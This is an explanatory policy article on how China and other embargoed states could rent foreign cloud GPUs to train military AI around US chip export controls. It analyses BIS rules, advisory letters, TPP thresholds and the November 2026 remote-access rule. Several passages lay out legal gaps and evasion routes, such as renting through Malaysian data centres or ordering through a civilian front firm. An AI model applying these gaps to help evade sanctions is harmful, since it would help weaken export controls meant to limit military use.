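# How sanctioned states could rent cloud computing to train military AI despite chip export bans

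## What does renting an AI chip involve, and what do export bans cover?

An export control requires a seller to get government permission before sending certain goods abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used such controls to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China, and since late 2023 it has applied them to every country under a US arms embargo. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS says its main concern is that these chips can train military AI for weapons, intelligence and command.

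People can use a chip that is in another country, though. Cloud providers, companies that rent out computers in their data centres over the internet, let a customer in Shanghai run a program on processors in Malaysia or Texas. US rules mostly did not cover such rentals until November 2026, when BIS (2026) issued a rule on remote access. A state that could not buy the chips might therefore still have trained military AI by renting them.

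### Chips, training and weights

An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) from the American firm Nvidia, built to do an enormous number of simple calculations at the same time. Nearly all of them are multiply-accumulate operations, which multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. The chip designer Qualcomm (2024) places this operation at the core of AI workloads. An ordinary processor can do the same calculations, but far more slowly.

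During training, the chip adjusts numbers called weights, which determine how an AI model turns an input into an output. For example, a model meant to find ships in satellite images starts with nearly random weights, so its answers are useless. The training software gives the model an image, compares its answer with the correct one, calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions, the model's answers become good. The software then saves the weights in a file, which is the product of the training.

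Running the finished model on a new image, which engineers call inference, leaves the weights unchanged and takes a tiny fraction of the arithmetic that training does. Training is one long job that nobody needs to watch in real time, so it can happen anywhere with enough chips and electricity. Inference happens each time somebody uses the model, and for some military purposes it has to happen in the field.

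### What the renter gets

To train a model on rented chips, a customer typically signs up with a cloud provider and reserves chips for hours, months or years. It uploads its training code and data, and the provider's machines run the code. The customer follows progress remotely and saves copies of the weights along the way. When the run ends, the customer downloads the final weights and stops paying. The chips stay in the provider's racks for the next customer to use.

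A customer's distance from the data centre hardly matters, because the heavy traffic stays inside it. Large training runs split the work across many chips, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. NVIDIA's H200 chip has a link of 900 gigabytes per second for this purpose. Only the code, the data and the results have to travel over the internet, and the results are comparatively small. Meta's language model Llama 2 70B has 70 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up about 140 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive.

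A customer that has the weights file can copy it to any machine with enough memory, including one with no American parts. The rental leaves no hardware for an inspector to find, and the provider cannot take the weights back by closing the account.

Tan (2026) writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that rented chips are more than sufficient for training the most advanced models and for intelligence analysis, but that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions still need chips within physical reach. A drone under radio jamming, for example, cannot connect to a data centre in another country. This limit applies to inference rather than training, so the drone could still carry a model trained on rented chips.

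### Measuring the job and measuring the chip

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Total processing performance (TPP) measures the processing power of a single chip, and BIS uses it to decide which chips need a licence.

BIS (2023) defined TPP in the rule that tightened the first chip ban:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

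MacTOPS is the highest number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip could in theory perform per second, in trillions. The formula includes the 2 because makers' datasheets count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so multiplying by the bit length makes speeds at different precisions comparable. The main control threshold is a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches by performing 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

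The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, about 3.3 times the threshold. NVIDIA's specification lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, but according to a footnote in the datasheet (NVIDIA, 2023), this figure is "with sparsity". It assumes that the chip skips multiplications by zero, which doubles its nominal speed. BIS does not count this shortcut, so the figure is halved to 989.5 trillion. That number already includes the factor of 2, so the TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The 8-bit figures give the same result (3,958 ÷ 2 × 8). At 64 bits, the precision that many scientific simulations use, the chip performs only 67 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 4,288, but BIS uses the highest value a chip can reach.

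At the theoretical 16-bit peak given in the same datasheet, a thousand H200s running for thirty days would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP). Real runs perform fewer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. TPP doesn't account for running time or the number of chips, so a customer with weaker chips can reach the same total by using more of them and running them for longer. BIS tried to address part of this with a second measure, performance density, which divides TPP by the area of the chip's silicon. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 also falls under the strictest control if its performance density is 5.92 or more. BIS wanted to stop buyers from combining small data-centre chips into the equivalent of a forbidden large one.

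### Three meanings of "sanctioned"

People apply the word "sanctioned" to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea alike, but US law treats them in three quite different ways.

China is under an arms embargo and controls on particular goods, such as advanced chips and the machines that make them. It is not under a general trade embargo, and a Chinese company can buy most American products without a licence. CustomsMobile's *Part 746* reproduces the headings of the part of the EAR that deals with embargoes, and that part has no section on China.

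Russia and Belarus share a section there, along with a list of goods for whole sectors of industry. The sanctions are broad, but some trade remains lawful.

Iran and North Korea are almost completely cut off. Each has its own embargo section, and BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the table that sorts countries into groups, lists both as supporters of terrorism. Chips bound for either country also need a licence at a much lower level of performance, starting at 8 trillion operations per second, which is less than half a per cent of what an H200 does at 8 bits. The Treasury also administers a comprehensive embargo against Iran, according to a footnote to the table on CustomsMobile. These differences matter because renting a chip is a service, which an embargo can forbid but a control on goods may not cover.

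All four countries belong to Country Group D:5, the EAR's name for countries under a US arms embargo. BIS copies the group's members from the State Department's list. China's entry includes Hong Kong, as Morrison Foerster's law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. Macau is outside the group, but the chip rules add it by name. Membership used to matter mostly for military and space goods. In a notice in the Federal Register (2019), BIS said that membership meant fewer exemptions and stricter review of licence applications for such goods in Venezuela's case. The chip rules gave the group a much larger role, because they check whether a company has its headquarters in a D:5 country as well as whether a shipment is going to one.

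The Entity List names organisations to which a seller may not send controlled items without a licence, wherever they are and whatever their government's standing. In October 2022 BIS singled out 28 Chinese organisations already on the list and extended the licence requirement for them to more goods made outside the United States. It had listed four of the 28 in 2015 over supercomputers that it believed were used for nuclear weapons work, and seven more in 2021 for supporting China's military or its weapons programmes. A Chinese buyer of AI chips can therefore face two separate restrictions, one on exports to China and another on sales to that organisation.

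Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, so BIS controls them through its foreign direct product rules. These rules treat an item made abroad with certain American software or technology as American for export control purposes.

### The chip bans, 2022 to 2026

The first ban came on 7 October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send specified high-performance chips, or computers containing them, to China. "Ban" is shorthand for this licence requirement. Sellers may apply, but BIS reviews most applications under a presumption of denial, so it normally refuses them.

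A year later BIS concluded that some chips below the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the banned ones. Its October 2023 rule, in force from 17 November, introduced TPP and performance density to cover those chips. The rule extended the licence requirement to all of D:5 and to other countries that the United States monitors for national security or missile technology reasons, except close partners. BIS would normally approve exports to those other countries. The rule also added the headquarters test, which requires a licence to supply the chips anywhere in the world to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS wanted to prevent such companies from setting up data centres abroad and training their models there. The test did not cover Chinese companies that rented computing from someone else's data centre, because they received no chips.

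In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January 2026, then loosened the ban by moving chips of the H200's class from presumed denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second; the H200, at 15,832 and 4,800, qualifies. The exporter must certify, among other things, that the exports will not delay American customers' orders and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States. An independent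 American laboratory must test samples of the chips before export.

Two of the conditions concern renting. The Chinese recipient must run know-your-customer checks on who its customers are and what they want, to stop prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. The applicant must also provide a list of remote users from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and four other places.

The relaxation is narrow. Licence applications still face a presumption of denial if the chips are going to Russia, Iran or North Korea, to China from a third country, or to a Chinese company's data centre outside China. Since January 2026, a Chinese company has therefore had a better chance of getting a licence for an H200 at its data centre in Shanghai than at one it owns in Kuala Lumpur.

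### Why BIS imposed them

BIS justified the 2022 ban chiefly by saying that China's military was using advanced computing to improve "the speed and accuracy of its military decision making, planning, and logistics", and for autonomous systems in electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It also cited the design and testing of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and, outside the military, mass surveillance. By 2023 BIS had shifted its emphasis to large AI models. The uses it was concerned about then included unmanned combat systems, automatic target recognition, missile guidance and cyber attacks.

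These lists mix two kinds of computing. Simulating a warhead or the airflow around a missile is numerical physics, which often needs high-precision arithmetic. Recognising a target involves training a model on examples. BIS tied four organisations to nuclear weapons work, which belongs to the first kind, so those cases provide little evidence about AI. The agency described applications of the second kind in general terms, which is enough to explain a policy but not to show how many chips any of those applications would need.

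China pursues military-civil fusion, a strategy of removing barriers between civilian research and the defence industry. Discussing a related control, on Americans who help Chinese chip factories, BIS observed that fusion makes it harder to tell which items serve a forbidden purpose, which weakens rules that depend on what the seller knows. The same reasoning fits the chip ban, which for its first three years carried a presumption of denial for almost every buyer in China, civilian or military. The January 2026 policy again relies on that kind of knowledge, since for H200-class chips it requires a Chinese data centre to find out who its remote customers are.

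## Why did renting a chip not count as exporting it?

Until 19 November 2026, US export law dealt mainly with transfers of goods, software and technical know-how. A rented chip stays in its rack, and from 2009 BIS told cloud providers that the computing they sold was a service outside most of its rules. Some prohibitions covered services, but only when an American knew the work would help certain weapons programmes or, from 2021, a military intelligence organisation.

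### The definition of an export

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. It also counts giving a foreigner inside the country controlled technology or source code, the human-readable form of a program. Transferring control of a spacecraft to a foreigner can be an export even if the spacecraft stays where it is, but there is no similar clause for computers. An American company that let a customer in Shanghai use a thousand chips for a month had therefore not exported the chips if they stayed in Texas.

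Two other terms cover chips that are already abroad. A reexport means sending a chip from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in a chip's end use or end user within the same foreign country, such as when a Malaysian firm sells its chips to another firm in Malaysia. It is less clear whether renting out the chips also counts as a transfer, which matters for the dispute over past rentals.

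### BIS's letters to cloud providers

In October 2008 a company asked BIS how the rules applied to selling computing capacity over the internet. Its customers stored data or ran programs, and it told BIS that a provider could not see which application a customer was running. BIS (2009) replied with an advisory opinion, a letter that applies the rules to the facts a company has submitted. It concluded that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. Sending the user controlled software or unpublished manuals as well could itself be an export.

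BIS added that a provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, since the service itself was outside the rules.

BIS also considered who exports the results of a computation. It reasoned that the user benefits most from taking the results out of the country, so the provider was not the exporter unless it was acting as the user's agent. A user abroad could not be the exporter either, because the EAR reserves that term for a person in the United States. By this reasoning, if a customer in Shanghai trains a model on chips in Texas, nobody is responsible as the exporter when the weights leave the country. BIS was writing about data in general, long before governments worried about the weights of large AI models.

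The letter also discusses an early restriction on remote access. Under an exception known as APP, companies could ship some computers abroad without a licence, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or remotely. BIS decided that this condition did not apply to a cloud in which nobody could tell which machine a given user was on. That reasoning makes sense for a shared pool of ordinary servers, but it would be harder to apply to a customer who reserves a thousand particular AI chips for several months.

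BIS's archived index, *Advisory Opinions*, lists a second letter, "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports", dated 11 January 2011. It dealt with foreign network administrators who might see controlled technology that customers had put on a provider's machines. BIS reasoned that a provider that is not an exporter cannot make a "deemed export", the term for releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States. In Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011), Clif Burns called this a mistake, because anyone who gives a foreigner access to controlled technology makes a deemed export, even if they export nothing else. His objection is a good one, but it concerns technical information and does not affect the conclusion about renting out processors.

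The third letter, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), extended the reasoning to software. Foreign users send data to a program on an American server and get the processed data back without downloading the program, so BIS found that no software was exported. It reached the same conclusion for foreign government users of certain restricted encryption programs, but acknowledged that some technology might be exported in the process. DeButts (2014) wrote that the letter completed the explanation of how providers could legally serve customers abroad without export authorisation.

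These letters were narrower than a regulation. BIS warned in 2009 that any departure from the facts in the company's request might change its answer, and none of the three letters dealt with AI chips. Still, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University came to the same view in 2023, after the first chip ban. It found that the EAR's controls on items, end uses and end users apply only to goods, software and technology, so they do not cover cloud services. The limits on what Americans may do were the only part of the EAR that BIS could use against a rental.

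### Chips abroad and chips at home

Tan separates two gaps in the controls, one for data centres in third countries and one for data centres in the United States.

A chip in a Malaysian data centre has usually been imported. When that shipment needs a licence, BIS can attach conditions, including limits on who may use the chip remotely. Tan writes that BIS has not historically used this power. BIS also had no licence to attach conditions to in Malaysia's case, because in practice a Malaysian company could import AI chips without one. That changed only in November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) imposed a licence requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and also restricted remote access. Before then, the main check on such a shipment was the headquarters test, which a Malaysian-owned data centre passed even if its customers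 were Chinese.

BIS had even less control over chips inside the United States. When one company there sells chips to another, the chips don't leave the country, so the sale doesn't need a BIS licence, even if the buyer is a subsidiary of a foreign company. CSET gave the example of Alibaba Cloud, the cloud business of the Chinese company Alibaba, which could buy chips for a data centre in Virginia that would need a licence to be shipped to Alibaba in China. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access to chips both inside and outside the United States.

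Tan thinks Chinese companies have relied mainly on data centres in third countries, probably because the US government has more legal and practical means of collecting intelligence within the United States. He also suggests that the government may have left the gaps open on purpose, to monitor Chinese companies' work, protect American cloud sales and keep the option of restricting access later. He infers this from the government's inaction, and BIS never gave it as a reason.

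### What the law already forbade

Two groups of rules restricted military business before November 2026. One controls items and the other controls what Americans do.

The rule with the broadest military coverage, BIS's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, is in the first group. It forbids anyone to export, reexport or transfer certain listed items without a licence if they know the items are for a military use in China or several other countries. It was written for transactions such as shipping a chip to an army laboratory. A laboratory that rents time on a chip receives no item, so by the reasoning of the 2009 letter the rule did not apply. The Entity List had the same limitation, because it restricts the supply of items to the organisations on it.

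The second group does cover services. eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, as of August 2026, forbids a "U.S. person" to "support" certain activities without a licence. Support includes performing any contract or service that the person knows may assist or benefit those activities, and renting out computing is a service. According to CSET, US persons are American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, American companies, and any person or data centre located in the United States. A separately established foreign subsidiary of an American cloud company is not a US person, although any Americans who work for it are.

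The forbidden activities involve nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and military intelligence, and the countries covered differ by activity. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) added military intelligence to carry out a 2018 law. The military-intelligence restriction covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and BIS reviews licence applications under a presumption of denial. BIS defines a military-intelligence end user as any intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services or national guard.

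That definition leaves out most of an army, so § 744.6 barred an American provider from knowingly renting chips to a Chinese military reconnaissance bureau but not to a supply regiment. In December 2022 Congress gave BIS authority over Americans' activities relating to foreign military, security and intelligence services. *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), a rule BIS proposed that July, would have used this authority to extend the limits to support for military end users and military production. The August 2026 text of § 744.6 still covered only the narrower list.

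CSET thought BIS could arguably have gone further and stopped Americans from renting controlled chips to anyone in China, but advised against it at the time. No other country has an equivalent rule, so foreign cloud companies could have avoided the restriction by taking Americans off their China sales teams, and American companies would have borne most of the cost.

### Why everything depended on knowledge

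The military end-use rule and the limits on US persons both apply only if somebody knows what the item or service is for. Under the EAR, being aware of a high probability that something is true or will happen counts as knowing it.

BIS expects sellers of goods to look into their customers and follow up warning signs. CSET pointed out that cloud services were exempt from this duty because they were not subject to the EAR. Providers did not have to record where their customers were or which chips they were using. To act against a provider, BIS had to show afterwards that the provider had known about the forbidden use.

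A provider that asked its customers few questions was therefore legally safer than one that asked many. Suppose a Chinese company rents chips in Texas to train a model that finds ships in satellite images, then gives the model to naval intelligence. An American provider would have broken the law by continuing to rent the company chips if it had read the company's contract with the navy, but probably not if it had seen only a company name and a credit card.

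### The statement of May 2025

BIS tried to make ignorance less comfortable on 13 May 2025. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which it presented as an update to its earlier advisory opinions, dealt with the training of AI models for parties headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. BIS listed activities that might need a licence if a company knew that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence:

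- shipping AI chips to a cloud provider, knowing that it will use them to train models for such parties;
- transferring chips that a cloud provider already has, knowing that the new user will train models for such parties;
- as a US person, providing any support or service, knowing that it may assist such training.

Each item on the list applies only if a company knows both who wants the training and what the model is for. Training a commercial chatbot for a Chinese company did not meet the second condition, and neither did training a model for military work outside intelligence and weapons of mass destruction. BIS wrote only about training, so it left open how it would treat a customer who rented chips to run a finished model.

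The statement did not change the regulations, but several law firms expected it to matter in enforcement. According to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025), BIS's guidance that month could give exporters the "knowledge" that triggers a licence requirement. Miller & Chevalier wrote in *Trade Compliance Flash* that BIS had put cloud providers on notice that customers from China and other D:5 countries might be training models for these purposes, and that in some cases it might use that notice to argue that a provider had known about the training. In *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded*, A&O Shearman expected BIS to demand more checks from every company in the supply chain, and thought that failing to check could increase a penalty.

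A general warning about Chinese customers does not amount to knowledge about a particular one. BIS told exporters and those who transfer chips not to "self-blind", meaning avoid information to escape the licence requirement, and published a list of warning signs. It also threatened to put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support the forbidden uses, even if they had broken no rule. That threat may have mattered more than the licence requirement to a Malaysian data centre that depends on American chips.

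### The AI Diffusion Rule and the H200 licences

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have made it easier to control cloud access abroad, because it required a licence to export AI chips almost everywhere, and BIS could have attached conditions to licences for countries such as Malaysia. Tan describes the rule's treatment of cloud access as "limited steps". The rule also created a control on the weights of certain AI models, but BIS removed that control in November 2026. Morrison Foerster writes that while the rule stood unenforced, it was unclear whether the parts that codified earlier BIS guidance were still valid.

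In its January 2026 policy on H200-class chips for China and Macau, BIS attached conditions on remote use to chip licences. Besides customer checks and a list of remote users, it required the exporter to confirm that nobody on the Entity List, and no military or military-intelligence end user, would get remote access to the chips. This went further than the limits on US persons because it excluded the whole military.

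The conditions also covered models trained on the chips. A data centre renting out the chips could not pass weights trained on them to a user the exporter had not disclosed, unless BIS agreed. It also could not give an excluded organisation remote access, even indirectly, to an algorithm trained on the chips. Without these terms, a permitted customer could have trained a model and given it to the army.

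The exporter had to rely on the data centre for most of this information. BIS said it would routinely confirm relevant parts of exporters' certifications by any method it thought appropriate, but the users, machines and records would all be in China. The conditions also applied only to chips exported under the new policy, so for most of 2026 an H200 licensed for Shanghai came with explicit limits on remote users, while the same chip in a Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia usually had none.

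### The same job from three customers

In this example, set in June 2026, a customer rents a thousand H200s for thirty days to train a model that recognises objects in satellite images. The American provider owns its data centre in Texas. The Malaysian provider owns its data centre in Malaysia, imported its chips before it had met any of these customers, and has no Americans involved in the deal. Neither provider sends the customer any controlled software or technical information.

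The private firm wants to map crops, and the university, which is on the Entity List, wants to study forests. The military customer could be a supply unit that plans truck routes or an intelligence unit that tracks ships, and the law treated the two differently. Each provider knows who its customer is and what the model is for.

| Customer in China | American provider in Texas | Malaysian provider in Malaysia |
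|---|---|---|
| Private firm | Lawful | Lawful |
| University on the Entity List | Lawful | Lawful |
| Military supply unit | Lawful under the EAR; other US rules might apply | Lawful under the EAR |
| Military intelligence unit | Unlawful without a licence, which BIS would normally refuse | Unclear: a service under the 2009 letter, possibly a transfer under the 2025 statement |

These answers follow from the published rules and letters, and concern US export law only. No court has tested them.

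The university's orders were lawful because nobody supplied it with an item. A seller would have needed a licence to supply it with the chips themselves. Section 744.6 would have forbidden the rental in Texas if the provider had known that the university was designing a nuclear weapon. BIS might have tried to prove that knowledge from the university's listing. If BIS had publicly listed the university for nuclear weapons work, a provider that went ahead without asking about the job would have had trouble claiming that it saw no risk.

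The supply unit's order in Texas fell outside both the military end-use rule, which covered items rather than services, and the limits on US persons, which covered military intelligence but not supply. An American provider would still have had to consider the State Department's arms regulations and the Treasury's sanctions, which apply separately from the EAR. In 2009, BIS told cloud companies that they might need a Treasury licence to serve certain countries or people.

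How the rules applied to the intelligence unit's rentals depended on the location of the data centre and the nationality of the provider. § 744.6 covered the American company because it was a US person and knew whom it was helping. The Malaysian company was not a US person, so BIS would have had to argue that letting the unit use the chips counted as transferring them. If an American sales manager had arranged the Malaysian deal, § 744.6 would have applied to the manager personally.

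This changes if the intelligence unit orders through a private firm and the provider believes the story about crops. The provider then lacks the knowledge that the prohibition requires, and the order looks the same as the lawful one in the first row.

### Were past rentals really lawful?

The November 2026 rule reopened the question for data centres that had already served Chinese companies. In the rule, BIS made what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of those earlier deployments. Law firms and analysts had mostly treated such rentals as legal. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley cites the 2009 and 2014 letters and concludes that US export controls did not previously bar data centres from providing remote access to places where shipping the chips would have needed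 a licence. Six months earlier, Tan had called the rentals "perfectly legal".

BIS's descriptions of the rule give some support to both sides. It calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", under which companies already needed a licence to export or transfer advanced chips "for" entities headquartered in D:5 countries. "For" is broader than "to" and could cover chips that a Malaysian company imports specifically for a Chinese tenant who will have sole use of them. But calling the new control an extension implies that the existing controls did not reach as far, and BIS said in its press release that the rule was "further aligning" protections on remote access with those on physical shipment.

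If letting a customer use a chip counted as an in-country transfer, the rules would also have covered more than BIS claimed in 2025. The headquarters test and the Entity List would have applied to rentals all along, and every order in the Malaysian column of the table, including the private firm's crop maps, would have needed a licence. Yet in May 2025 BIS warned only about models for weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. It would have been strange to limit the warning to those uses if BIS thought every such rental already needed a licence.

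On the published texts, Wiley has the stronger case for ordinary rentals, in which a data centre bought chips for its general business and later rented some to a Chinese company. The case is weaker for a company that shipped chips abroad knowing they would be used to train a model for military intelligence, because that shipment was an export and was already prohibited before the 2025 statement. Chips bought for a single Chinese tenant fall between the two. BIS had never addressed that arrangement in its advisory opinions, and a provider relying on the 2009 letter would have to show that its business resembled the shared computing service described there.

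## By what routes could rented computing end up in a military system?

Rented computing could reach a military system by four routes. A military body could rent the chips itself, or a defence-linked university or laboratory could rent them for research. A civilian company could train a general model on rented chips, and the military could later adapt it on its own machines. The military could also download and adapt a published model whose developer had used rented chips. A cloud provider learns less about the military purpose when the route exposes fewer military secrets to it. Until November 2026 that mattered a great deal, because US law depended mostly on what the provider knew.

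### A military body rents the chips itself

Suppose a naval command rents chips abroad to train a model that finds ships in satellite images. The command sends its images and training code out of the country and gets the trained weights back. The provider has a contract in the command's name and stores the command's data on its machines.

An American provider would break the law by knowingly doing this for military intelligence, though not necessarily for another part of the navy. Since 19 November 2026, an exporter has also needed a licence to supply chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will give customers headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster. That is about 758 H200s. A modest military rental of 100 H200s, or about 1.6 million TPP, would not reach the threshold by itself.

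The navy exposes much less if it rents from a Chinese provider that keeps its Nvidia chips in China. No data leaves the country, and no American has to know about the deal. CSET concluded in 2023 that the United States has no control over such a service unless US persons take part in the sale. Chips licensed for China since January 2026 are in principle an exception, because the policy in the Federal Register (2026) requires the Chinese recipient to screen out unauthorised remote users.

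Some demand for direct rental exists. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that in July 2024 a unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, advertised for a computing supplier that could provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. They do not say where the chips would have been located. A military customer seems more likely to choose a Chinese supplier, since renting openly from a foreign company would reveal the customer and its work.

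### A defence-linked university or laboratory rents for research

A university can rent chips under its own name for work that looks like ordinary research, and much of that work is ordinary research. It sends data and code to the provider and gets back model weights or simulation results. Researchers who plan to publish the work anyway lose little by sending it abroad.

The provider knows who the customer is but may not be able to tell what the research is for. The same method for cleaning up radar images could help map floods or find tanks, and even the researchers may not know how it will be used. Many of these universities are on the Entity List, but under the reasoning in BIS's 2009 letter, the list did not cover rentals.

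The November 2026 rule may not change much for small research jobs. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which researches military aircraft and missiles, rented servers with eight H200s each from Chinese companies in 2026, according to the Reuters investigation *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (AsiaOne, 2026). One such server has a TPP of about 127,000, roughly one per cent of the new threshold. The university rented them to fine-tune AI models and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

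However, a university usually produces a method, a prototype or a paper, which a defence company then has to rebuild with military data, test and fit into a working system. The company may not use any of the rented computing for this work. A university's rental contract is therefore good evidence of access to chips, but much weaker evidence that the chips contributed to a weapon.

### A civilian company trains a model and the military adapts it

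Developers build most large language models in stages. In pre-training, usually the longest stage, the model learns general patterns from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public internet. In fine-tuning, a developer trains the pre-trained model a little further on a smaller set of specialised examples. The two stages can happen years apart, on different machines and in different organisations.

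A Chinese company could therefore pre-train a model on rented chips in Malaysia, download the weights and sell the model at home. A military unit could copy the weights to its own servers and fine-tune the model on secret intelligence reports. The company would have sent only general data and code abroad, and the intelligence reports would have stayed on the military's network.

The Malaysian provider would correctly see a commercial customer training a commercial product. Even the company might not know about the military use, because the contract could come a year after the training. The BIS (2025) warning about training for Chinese parties applied only where somebody knew of a forbidden use, and in this example nobody would have known of one when the company rented the chips.

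BIS could argue that providers' general knowledge of military use is now enough. PLA units have publicly asked for models from well-known Chinese developers, so a provider that rents chips to one of those developers should expect the military to use its next model. Miller & Chevalier thought that the May 2025 statement might allow this argument in some cases. But military intelligence is a small part of the PLA, and a provider could expect the PLA to use a popular model without knowing that an intelligence unit will.

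BIS's November 2026 rule avoids this problem by requiring a licence for large-scale access by D:5 companies, whether or not anyone knows of a military use. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. A company pre-training a large model is much more likely to exceed 12 million TPP than a laboratory fine-tuning one, so the rule affects this route most.

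McFaul and Bresnick's work suggests that Chinese developers' models do reach the military. They analysed thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the PLA published over three years, and found requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others. In August 2025, one unit requested a DeepSeek-based system to translate, extract information, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles.

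Separate evidence bears on the use of rented chips. Tan writes that Alibaba has used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train its latest language models. McFaul and Bresnick note that many of the military's models, including DeepSeek's, were trained on US-designed chips, which a developer may own or rent. Together these accounts make it likely that some model trained on rented chips has reached or will reach the PLA, but neither documents a particular model moving from a rented data centre to a military server.

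### The military adapts a published model

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. A military laboratory can download them, disconnect its machines from the internet and fine-tune the model on secret data. Because the laboratory needs no contract with the developer, the developer has no customer to check. The company that rented out the chips for the original training is even further removed from the laboratory.

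US export law does little to restrict downloads of published model weights. Even the AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights, which BIS never enforced, exempted published models. Controls on rentals can affect which models developers train in future, but they cannot remove copies people already have.

McFaul and Bresnick report that in a May 2025 tender, a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to use with two open-weight models, DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. The laboratory wanted to model how objects appear to radar-like and infrared sensors. The larger model takes up about 140 gigabytes, and sixteen H100s have a combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory. With those chips, the laboratory could have run and adapted both models on its own premises without renting computing.

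The tender also illustrates how little a particular rental may matter. The 70-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had published by then was a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained further, so the laboratory was probably asking for a model that an American company had originally built. If a military can choose among many published models, including American ones, rented chips help it only to the extent that a model trained on them is better than the next best one.

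### Would a military trust a foreign company's computers?

The main objection is that no sensible military would put secret work on computers owned by a foreign company, least of all an American one. This is a strong objection to a military body renting abroad, because in ordinary training the chips have to process the data in readable form, so whoever controls the machines could in principle copy the data, the code and the weights. Tan notes that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, but that they could technically do so.

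Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also lets US intelligence agencies compel American providers, without a warrant, to hand over the communications of foreigners outside the country (McKinney, 2026, *Victory! 702 has Expired!*). The authority lapsed on 12 June 2026, but a court had approved a one-year certification in March, and collection can continue until the certification expires (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). In November the government asked Congress to restore the law.

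The agencies rely heavily on Section 702. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on information collected under it, according to NPR's *A key US spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026). It is less clear that a training dataset or a file of model weights counts as a communication under the law. But Tan describes the law more broadly, as giving the government access to intelligence information held by American cloud providers, so the Chinese military would be unwise to assume that its datasets and weights are exempt.

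Moving from Texas to Malaysia reduces the legal exposure, because a provider with no American ties is harder for the US government to compel. But the data centre is still outside China's control, and American intelligence agencies could try to break into it without the provider's help, so it isn't safe for secrets.

China's government distrusts the chips as well as the companies that rent them out. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to get into a device or control it. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors.

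That suspicion is mainly a reason not to install Nvidia chips in China, where a compromised chip might sit inside a sensitive network. A rented chip abroad never enters the network. But the customer has to trust the weights that come back, since someone who controls the machines could have tampered with the training. A military could test the model before using it, but testing might not find a fault that appears only in rare circumstances.

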